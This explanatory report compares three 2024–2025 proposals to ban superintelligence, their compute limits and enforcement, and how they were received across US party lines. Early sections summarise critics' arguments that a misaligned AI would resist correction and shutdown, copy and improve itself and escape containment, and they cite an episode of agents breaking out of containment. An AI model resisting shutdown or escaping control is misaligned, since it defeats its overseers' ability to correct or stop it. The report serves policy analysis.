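# How proposals to prohibit superintelligence were received across party lines, 2024–2025

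## Why a partisan backlash was expected

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Between October 2024 and November 2025, three non-profit organisations published prohibition proposals, which ask governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold, instead of regulating how people use it. ControlAI, a campaign group, issued *A Narrow Path*; the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence; and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement.

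A demand to prohibit superintelligence seemed likely to split the parties in the United States. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January 2025 with advisers who wanted AI built fast. Yet when the Future of Life Institute released its statement on 22 October 2025, the signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. This support was cross-partisan, meaning it came from people identified with opposing parties, whether or not they shared reasons or acted together. How surprising it was depends on who was asking for the ban and what had happened to milder proposals in the previous two years.

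### What the critics of superintelligence fear

A superintelligence would surpass every human in science, software, strategy and persuasion at once, as a chess program already does in chess alone. Campaigners define the exact threshold differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the October 2025 statement (dated later on the institute's website), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Performance could be tested task by task, but it is much harder to test in advance whether a system would be more powerful than a nation. A system might also meet the institute's definition well before it met ControlAI's.

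The argument that superintelligence is dangerous starts with how AI systems are made. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. MIRI (2025) describes such systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers can test how the system behaves, but they cannot simply read its aims off the numbers. Critics also argue that, whatever a system's aims, it will usually get further with more computing power and money, and will get nowhere if someone switches it off. A system whose aims came out slightly wrong in training would therefore have a reason to resist correction. That matters little while people can overpower the system, but critics say they could not overpower one that out-plans its operators in every field.

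In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a guest author argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown. In the September 2026 opinion piece *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes swarms of autonomous systems that overpower governments, and points to the OpenAI agents that had broken out of containment and into another company that summer. Those agents fell far short of superintelligence, so the episode is evidence for only one step of the argument, that containment can fail.

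The organisations are not equally sure of the outcome. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally, provided the builders use anything like current methods. The Future of Life Institute gives a longer and milder list of harms, with lost jobs and lost civil liberties well before extinction. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the case rests on extrapolation. Much of the dispute is about whether present methods will soon lead to such a system (ControlAI thinks it could arrive before 2030) and whether methods of control will keep up if they do. Dastin reports in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (Reuters) that many people in the technology industry and the US government consider the worry unwarranted and think a pause would harm innovation and growth.

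### The three organisations and their money

ControlAI is the youngest of the three and the most openly political. Its *About Us* page describes work that includes drafting bills for the UK and the US, influencing policymakers and making videos. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), which lets a non-profit lobby without limit and keep its donors private. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names one backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The group is small, with 9 to 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI's leaders want it to be much bigger. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give them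 a "concrete chance" of an international prohibition within the next few years.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, already works on that scale. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its *Finances* page reports spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme. Tallinn sits on its board and has donated. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a conservative research group, values his 2021 cryptocurrency gift at $665.8 million. The institute refuses money from governments and from AI companies, including Musk's.

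MIRI is the oldest. From 2000 to about 2022, its staff worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without causing a catastrophe. They have since turned to warning the public and policymakers, with a separate team for each. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, had a goal of $6 million. It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

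Opponents would have found only modest support in these accounts for calling the proposals a Democratic project. Moskovitz is a large donor to Democratic campaigns, but he gave his $10 million after all three documents were published. Musk, the institute's early patron, had spent 2024 campaigning for Trump. Effective altruism was an easier target. Many members of this philanthropic movement worry about AI, and it has few supporters among Trump's technology advisers. InfluenceWatch lists Founders Pledge, a group from the movement, among the institute's funders.

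### What had happened to milder ideas

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major laboratory paused. The letter's critics ranged from AI ethics researchers, who thought it fed hype about distant dangers, to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said a pause would benefit China.

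In September 2024, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it.

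Three weeks later, on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

The pause letter's critics had no party in common, and the fight over SB 1047 was among Democrats. Someone who had followed only those two episodes would have expected a ban on superintelligence to fail, since a six-month pause and a set of safety duties had already failed, but not to fail along party lines. The repeal and the Paris speech made a partisan split seem likely. Both were party cues, signals from a party's leaders to its voters about which side of an issue is theirs, and they came from a party that held the White House and both chambers of Congress. If Republicans learned from them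 that AI safety was a Biden cause, it seemed obvious that they would oppose a demand far stronger than anything in Biden's order and that Democrats would take it up.

Vance's Paris speech was a less clear cue than the headlines suggested, though. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an opinion piece for the conservative Daily Signal, Hodges (2025) quotes Vance as saying he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window". Hodges also read the speech as a warning to Big Tech as well as Europe and the Chinese Communist Party. A Republican could agree with the whole speech and still be undecided about whether companies should build superintelligence.

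### The split on the American right

Trump's coalition is divided over Big Tech, which Hodges mentioned. The tech right has ties to Silicon Valley and wants AI built fast and lightly regulated. Two of its members held the relevant White House posts in 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that Kratsios had recently dismissed the idea of an existential risk from AI. A week before the October 2025 statement, Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned of the risks.

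The populist right distrusts large technology companies. Its best-known voice on AI is Bannon, who had also endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Dastin wrote that support from such figures might signal growing unease about AI among populists at a time when people with Silicon Valley ties held influential roles under Trump. Transformer extended this reading to the religious right, citing signatories such as Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. Both readings rest on a handful of prominent people, so they don't show how many Republican voters feel the same way. Transformer's publisher also receives money from the Future of Life Institute, as the article discloses.

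Still, the split between the tech right and the populists makes the forecast less certain, because the tech right held the government posts in 2025 but the populists had large audiences. If officials like Sacks spoke for the whole party, Republican voters would hear a single message and a backlash would probably follow. If Bannon and others kept telling those voters the opposite, the fight over superintelligence might be within the Republican party instead of between the parties.

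### What would count as a backlash

Partisan backlash means opposition that forms along party lines because of who backs a proposal or what it demands. It has four observable signs, each of which needs to be interpreted with some care.

1. Party leaders attack the proposal. Their target has to be the proposal itself or the idea of a ban. Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic does not qualify, and neither does a speech against regulation in general.
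2. Voters divide by party. The measure is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the two parties' supporters on the same survey question. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favoured a ban, the gap would be 20 points. A gap that widens after leaders have spoken is better evidence than one that was there from the start.
3. Supporters from one party withdraw. Signatories might ask the organisers to remove their names, or disown the cause in public. Mere silence is much weaker evidence, because most people who sign an open letter never mention it again.
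4. Bills find sponsors on one side only. A single bill proves little, as many bills have only a few sponsors, so the pattern across several bills matters more.

The four signs of a partisan backlash need not appear together. A party's leaders can attack a proposal without changing their voters' minds. The signs also don't measure whether a proposal succeeds. If both parties opposed a prohibition and it died in Congress, it would be defeated without a partisan backlash, much as SB 1047 was. The absence of these signs means less while few voters have heard of a proposal, because politicians rarely attack an idea that few people are discussing.

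The order of events matters too, since a cue can only affect opinions that people form or report after it.

- October 2024: ControlAI publishes *A Narrow Path*.
- 5 November 2024: Trump wins the presidential election.
- December 2024: ControlAI starts approaching British parliamentarians, with no contacts among them, by lgonza's account.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
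- 11 February 2025: Vance speaks in Paris.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares's book appears, and MIRI puts a tentative draft treaty on the book's website.
- Mid-October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence, together with a national poll.
- November 2025: MIRI's Technical Governance Team publishes its draft international agreement.

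## What the three documents would prohibit

All three documents would stop companies and governments from building superintelligence, but they differ on which activities count as building it and on what would have to happen before anyone could start again. The October 2025 statement is one sentence long. *A Narrow Path* is a plan in three phases. The MIRI agreement, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty with twenty definitions and a commentary.

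### The plan in *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* as a response to the possibility that AI could drive humanity to extinction. The plan is meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable afterwards. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls it a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and then flourish.

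In Phase 0, each country would pass laws and set up an independent regulator to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add a treaty and international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, so that rivalry between states does not undo the national laws. In Phase 2, people would build AI that transforms society but stays under human control, using a science of intelligence that nobody has yet worked out. The plan therefore ends with very powerful AI, and the 20 years are time to prepare for it. The science may not be ready by then, and a government that treated the 20 years as an expiry date could let the ban lapse with the problem unsolved.

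Phase 0 rests on four safety conditions, which starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticised the plan, lists as follows:

- No AI may improve other AIs.
- No AI may be capable of breaking out of its environment, meaning the computers and networks its operators have assigned to it.
- No AI may be "unbounded". ControlAI later explained this as an AI without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.
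- No AI may reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

Only the fourth condition describes superintelligence. The other three block ways a weaker system could become superintelligent or escape control, and they would affect far more of the industry. starship006 called the conditions fairly costly and expected the measures behind them to be unpopular. The rule against AIs improving AIs shows why. ControlAI tried to narrow it to "found systems", meaning programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a human programmer. But every modern chatbot is a found system in this sense, so the rule would still apply to any laboratory that uses one language model to help build the next.

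ControlAI followed *A Narrow Path* with a campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, that includes short policy briefs for governments. One of these, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, is the clearest source for numbers. It is meant for use in any country and sets limits in FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total in a training run measures the run's size. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP allows ten times as many operations as a limit of 10²⁴.

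The brief proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to show how it would limit the risks and shut the system down. Cloud providers and data centres that can run more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Anyone who builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically unless the product makes the model significantly more capable. The four prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. If a developer broke one, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. *A Narrow Path* goes further and would let regulators dissolve a company and auction its assets in extreme cases.

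ControlAI adapted the brief for American politicians. A footnote in the US version argues that the application licence fits a view common in Congress, that each industry's own regulator should handle AI. Without the licence, a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

Most of ControlAI's brief describes a licensing authority like those that already exist for medicines and nuclear power, and banning superintelligence is one of the authority's powers. A politician could support the proposal mainly as regulation. This makes it easier to back than a ban alone, but it also makes it harder to tell how strongly a supporter favors the ban.

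### The October 2025 statement and its two conditions

According to Hardin, the statement's main demand is "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

The sentence comes with a short introductory paragraph, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Superintelligence is defined there as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the wording in Hardin's press release is "most". The difference would matter in a law, since a system could be better than everyone at most tasks years before it was better at essentially all of them. According to the paragraph, the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public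 figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a single sentence is enough for that purpose.

The first condition for ending a ban leaves open who would judge whether it had been met. A government could ask its national academy of sciences, survey AI researchers or set up an international panel like the one on climate change, and these might well disagree. It would also have to decide whether to count researchers employed by AI companies. The condition sets no threshold for "broad" either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. The other 62% put the chance lower, but that does not amount to agreeing that the project is safe. By any ordinary reading, the condition was unmet in 2023, but it is much less clear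 what survey result would meet it.

Scientists usually reach consensus by studying something that exists, but the condition would require them to agree before anyone had built a superintelligence, using evidence from weaker systems. Someone could sign the statement reading it as a permanent ban, because they think such evidence can never settle the matter, or as a short pause, because they expect a breakthrough in two years.

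The requirement for public buy-in is even vaguer. It could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the statement doesn't specify which country's public has to agree. Superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya, but no institution exists through which they could consent. The statement also leaves unclear whether the public would approve superintelligence once or each project separately. It does require both conditions, so neither scientific consensus nor public buy-in alone would lift the ban.

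The statement also leaves out who would impose the prohibition and what the penalty would be. A supporter might have in mind an American law, a United Nations treaty or something in between.

### The coalition in the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues supply nearly everything the statement omits. In Article I, each member state promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Because nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence, members must also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it. The wording is nearly identical to that of the first article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* book website.

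The coalition would start with the United States and China, because the drafters think a pause by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and any council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

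Other states would have reasons to join. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the drafters describes the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states do without nuclear weapons and may use nuclear power in return. The MIRI agreement has a similar structure. Members keep today's AI and may run large numbers of AI chips under supervision, while non-members lose access to the chips.

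### Limits on training, chips and research

The agreement sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may carry out post-training, which is further training of a model that already exists.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report a new run in advance, disclose its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
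- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models already above the limit in mid-2025. People could go on using these models, since many were free to download and no government could recall them. The post-training limit is meant to prevent large improvements to them. The Technical Body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which could allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

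The agreement also covers hardware, because a limit on training would mean little if nobody could see the training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Members would have 120 days to find and declare all such clusters. After that, they would have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and destroy old chips only under supervision. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them.

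The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the absolute limit of 10²⁴. A cheat could secretly link several small clusters, so members must also monitor the sale and networking of chips.

The most contentious part is the limit on research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that the limits on training would fail without it, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues put the historical reduction at a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, and eventually an ordinary computer would be enough.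 Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

The agreement would ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps developers evade monitoring. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement is meant to exempt specialised systems, but this exception may be difficult to apply because a better training method for a medical model may also work for a general one.

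### Verification, enforcement and the way out

The agreement is designed on the assumption that the United States and China will not trust each other. Each would use its own satellites and intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres, and members could demand inspections of suspicious sites. Research is harder to detect than a data centre, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

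If inspectors found a violation, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then move to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. This language is broad enough to cover sabotage or force, and it also applies to non-member states. A country that withdrew would gain little freedom, because Article I commits the remaining members to assist, or at least not impede, one another's reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-member states. It would also lose access to supervised AI chips.

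The restrictions have no end date, and the drafters expect they might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The second condition resembles the scientific consensus in the October 2025 statement, but none of the three corresponds to that statement's condition of public buy-in. World leaders would decide when to lift the restrictions, and they could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

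Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some useful AI, cost the industry and financial markets money, and end the American lead. They also write that the political will for it does not exist, and propose that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### One training run under each document

| | *A Narrow Path* | October 2025 statement | MIRI agreement |
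|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban | At least 20 years | Until both conditions hold | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |
| What triggers it | A forbidden capability, or training without a required licence | Developing superintelligence, with no measurable limit | Training above the FLOP limits, or restricted research |
| What lifts it | Stable international institutions and a science of controllable AI | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Reliable alignment methods and controls on misuse, with details left to negotiators |
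| Who enforces it | National regulators, later with international institutions | Unspecified | Member states, led by the United States and China |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly AI developers and cloud providers | Unspecified | AI companies, chip owners, researchers and member governments |

If in force, the three documents would differ widely in how they treated a company that wanted to start a training run the size of GPT-4's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

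Under ControlAI's proposal, the company would need a licence, because the run is twice the 10²⁵ limit in the brief. Its data centre would need one as well, because a centre just under the limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would take more than six years to finish the run. It is harder to predict whether the company would get its licence. A model like GPT-4 does not surpass humans at general tasks, but the company would also have to produce a safety case, and the regulator would decide whether it was good enough.

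The October 2025 statement can fairly be read as either allowing or prohibiting a training run that uses as much computation as GPT-4's. One supporter could say the run is allowed because GPT-4 was not superintelligent. Another could point out that leading AI companies say they intend to build superintelligence, and treat every large model as part of its development. The same amount of computation would also produce a better model with 2025 methods than it did for GPT-4.

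The MIRI agreement would forbid the company from training GPT-4, because the run would use 20 times the computation allowed for a new model. The company would need an exemption from the Technical Body, and exempting a general-purpose chatbot would defeat the purpose of the treaty. It could not train the model quietly on unmonitored hardware, since the run would take about 40 years on 16 H100s. If it already owned GPT-4 when the agreement took effect, it could keep running the model, but any single round of further training could use at most 0.5% of the original computation.

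So the MIRI agreement settles whether the run may go ahead, ControlAI's brief settles whether the company needs permission, and the statement settles neither.

### Whether a law can define superintelligence

A common objection to any such ban is that no legislature could define what it was banning. The three organisations' own definitions lend this objection some support. A court could not easily decide whether a system outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks without a list of tasks and a way to score them. The definition in the MIRI agreement would be even harder for a prosecutor to use, because it covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the only conclusive test would be the destruction itself. A company could also deny that it was aiming at superintelligence.

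A sub-clause of Article II in Scher and colleagues' agreement presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector then has to establish how much computation the developer used and whether it had permission, but does not have to define superintelligence. The drafters compare their limits to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without having to define an unacceptably destructive weapon.

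This reply works as a defence of enforceability. Laws often forbid a measurable step towards a harm because the harm itself is hard to prove or comes too late to punish. But people can still disagree about which number to choose. The drafters say they would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses compute thresholds as a proxy term in AI regulation and examines how legal rules become misspecified, so that following their wording no longer serves their purpose. A FLOP limit can catch large but harmless models, which is why there are exemptions, and can miss a dangerous system built with little computation. The drafters concede that a new approach to AI with less need for specialised chips would force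 them to revise the agreement and could make it much harder to enforce.

Even ordinary AI is hard to define. Scher and colleagues adapted their definition from a whistleblower bill by Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator. They admit that it may be too broad and that the final text would need to make clear that it excludes spellcheckers.

People who share the drafters' worries choose very different limits on training compute. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed his own limits seven months before the October 2025 statement. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that humanity should "close the gates" to superintelligence. An example in an appendix uses a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times the MIRI limit and 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

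### What support for the statement implies

As Aguirre's example shows, a person can want superintelligence prohibited and still think that the MIRI agreement would ban ordinary products. Signing the statement does not commit anyone to a FLOP limit, a research ban or Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Even people who favour a treaty disagree about its form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends a conditional treaty that combines measures governments could adopt immediately with a structure that adapts as research proceeds.

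In a later published version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present the MIRI agreement as what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. It is one of several possibilities, and ControlAI's licensing system is another. Someone who supports the statement would not necessarily support the agreement either. World leaders could end the agreement's restrictions without consulting the public, and someone who signed the statement because of its second condition might object to that.

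Both support and opposition therefore have to be counted document by document. The statement's signatories have endorsed a goal and two conditions for abandoning it. ControlAI's supporters may have endorsed a regulator, and the MIRI agreement would need governments willing to accept specific burdens. A Republican who signed the statement and then rejected the MIRI agreement because of its Chinese inspectors would not have changed sides.

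## Theories and experiments on why issues divide parties

People from opposing parties may support the same demand for at least four reasons: their leaders have said nothing about it yet, they share a fear, they want the same measure for unrelated reasons, or they all distrust the large companies that oppose it. Any of these could explain why Bannon and Rice signed the same statement in October 2025, but they imply different predictions about what would happen next, which polls and votes can disprove.

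### Party leaders had not yet taken sides

Most people have no settled opinion about most policies. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people form an opinion when a pollster asks for one, using messages they have recently heard and not rejected. Most of these messages come from politicians and the media, and people tend to reject those they recognise as coming from the other side. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of views on immigration, summarises Zaller's idea as the public relying on elites instead of working through complex issues alone.

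Zaller expected that when both parties' leaders send the same message, the people who follow politics most closely support it most, whatever their party. When leaders disagree, he expected these people to divide by party, because they hear both messages and can tell which one comes from their own party. People who ignore politics hardly change their views in either case.

Edward Carmines and James Stimson described a slower version of this process in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of race in American politics. Until the early 1960s, the two parties did not differ consistently on civil rights. Then their leaders took distinct positions, above all in the 1964 presidential election. Voters noticed and gradually sorted themselves to match. Most issues never go this far, because the process requires leaders to keep up a clear disagreement for years.

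American party leaders had not yet divided over AI when Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), which also includes four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for regulation, partly because legislators had no established party cues to follow. Sponsors could also put a bill forward in the policy area where it would meet less partisan conflict, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A bill about algorithms, for example, might go forward as insurance law or as criminal justice law. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists coordinated better and AI became linked to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, and the case studies cover only laws that passed,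 so they probably make cooperation look easier than it was.

If the leaders' silence explains the support for a ban, the partisan gap should widen once leaders take clear and opposing positions on it, first among people who follow politics. The explanation would be wrong if the gap among these voters were still narrow after they had heard their leaders disagree for a year or two. It is hard to say when that disagreement begins, though. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) argues that Trump's order on AI regulation clarified where each faction stands. But someone could agree with that order, which aims at a light national framework, and still want superintelligence banned.

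### A goal that both parties share

Donald Stokes distinguished position issues from valence issues in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963). On position issues, such as how much welfare the government should pay, parties offer different goals and voters choose between them. On valence issues, such as reducing corruption, everybody wants the same outcome, and parties compete over which of them is more likely to deliver it.

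Keeping human control over machines looks like a valence issue, because no party wants to lose control and the wish to keep it does not depend on views about taxes or the size of government. The parties might still fight over the remedy, as they do over how to reduce crime, but fear of losing control should remain about equally common among their supporters. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans say AI will threaten humanity's future, which fits this explanation so far. If that gap became large after party leaders took opposing sides, the explanation would fail.

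Even if the explanation is right, the shared goal of keeping control of machines may protect a ban less than its supporters hope. People can hold that goal and still see no need for a ban because they think the danger is imaginary. Americans of both parties also want to avoid falling behind China. If a politician convinces voters that a ban would put the country behind, they will have to choose between two shared goals.

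### Agreement without shared reasons

The law professor Cass Sunstein noticed that judges often agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about why. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) argues that this is a strength of the legal system, because people with incompatible religious and philosophical views can settle a particular question without first agreeing on the principles behind it. A pastor might want superintelligence prohibited because it would rival human beings, and a trade unionist because it would take jobs. Neither has to persuade the other, and the pastor would still support the prohibition if the argument about jobs turned out to be wrong.

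The October 2025 statement only partly fits this description. The judges Sunstein describes agree on a concrete result and leave the theory vague. He also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle such as free speech but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. The statement's supporters are closer to the reverse, because they accept the same sentence but can disagree about what it forbids.

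If this account is right, support should weaken once a proposal specifies the details. People who endorse the statement should be less willing to endorse the MIRI agreement, which includes FLOP limits and foreign inspectors. Equal support for both would be evidence against the explanation.

Whether the losses would fall mainly on one party depends on how closely people's reasons line up with their party, as religious and economic reasons often do in the United States. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators who had agreed on "soft" measures came into conflict over stronger ones, which suggests that details can at least bring out party differences.

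### Distrust of large companies

Conflict between insiders and outsiders can divide both the left and the right. Populists in both parties tend to think that a small elite has captured the government, and some of the richest companies in the world are trying to build superintelligence. A populist could therefore favour a ban without accepting any of MIRI's beliefs about alignment. This explanation fits Bannon much better than Rice, who belongs to her party's establishment.

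If views on a ban depend mainly on distrust of companies, voters in each party should disagree with their own leaders more than with the other party's voters. This explanation would fail if populist voters adopted their leaders' view. The tech right's business ties may make that less likely, because voters tend to follow their party less readily when they suspect that special interests shaped its position.

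There is already some evidence against this explanation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats' views have since become much more negative and Republicans' more positive. If distrust of AI companies becomes a Democratic attitude, it is unlikely to unite populists on both sides.

### Telling the explanations apart

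A poll that finds equal support in both parties is consistent with all four explanations, so the evidence from 2025 alone is not enough to choose between them. Their predictions differ more clearly for cases where Republican leaders attack a ban or Congress has to write one.

| Explanation | If Republican leaders attack a ban | If Congress writes a detailed ban |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders had not taken sides | Republican support falls, first among attentive voters | Little changes until leaders divide over the bill |
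| A shared goal | Republicans stay as afraid as before, even if fewer want a ban | Voters argue about the remedy but remain equally afraid |
| Different reasons | Little changes, unless the attack is about details | Support falls, possibly in both parties |
| Distrust of companies | Many Republican voters side against their leaders | Establishments in both parties resist, and populists in both keep pushing |

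More than one of these explanations could be true. Voters in both parties might share a fear but follow their leaders on what to do about it. If so, an attack on the ban by Republican leaders would divide voters by party over the ban but not over the fear. A survey with questions only about the ban would not show that voters still shared the fear.

### What party-cue experiments found

In a typical party-cue experiment, researchers describe a policy, tell randomly chosen participants which party supports it, and compare their answers with those of people who got different information or none. Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reported four such studies, which psychologists and political scientists still cite as evidence of how strong party influence can be.

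For the first study, Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. Each read what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The stringent version paid $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of a year and a half. Every real programme at the time fell between the two. The report also stated that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse, and quoted a politician from each party. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

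| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred the harsh plan with Democratic backing to the lavish plan without it. Conservatives gave the highest rating in the study to the lavish plan when Republicans supported it. The students did not think they had followed their party. When Cohen asked what had influenced them, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25.

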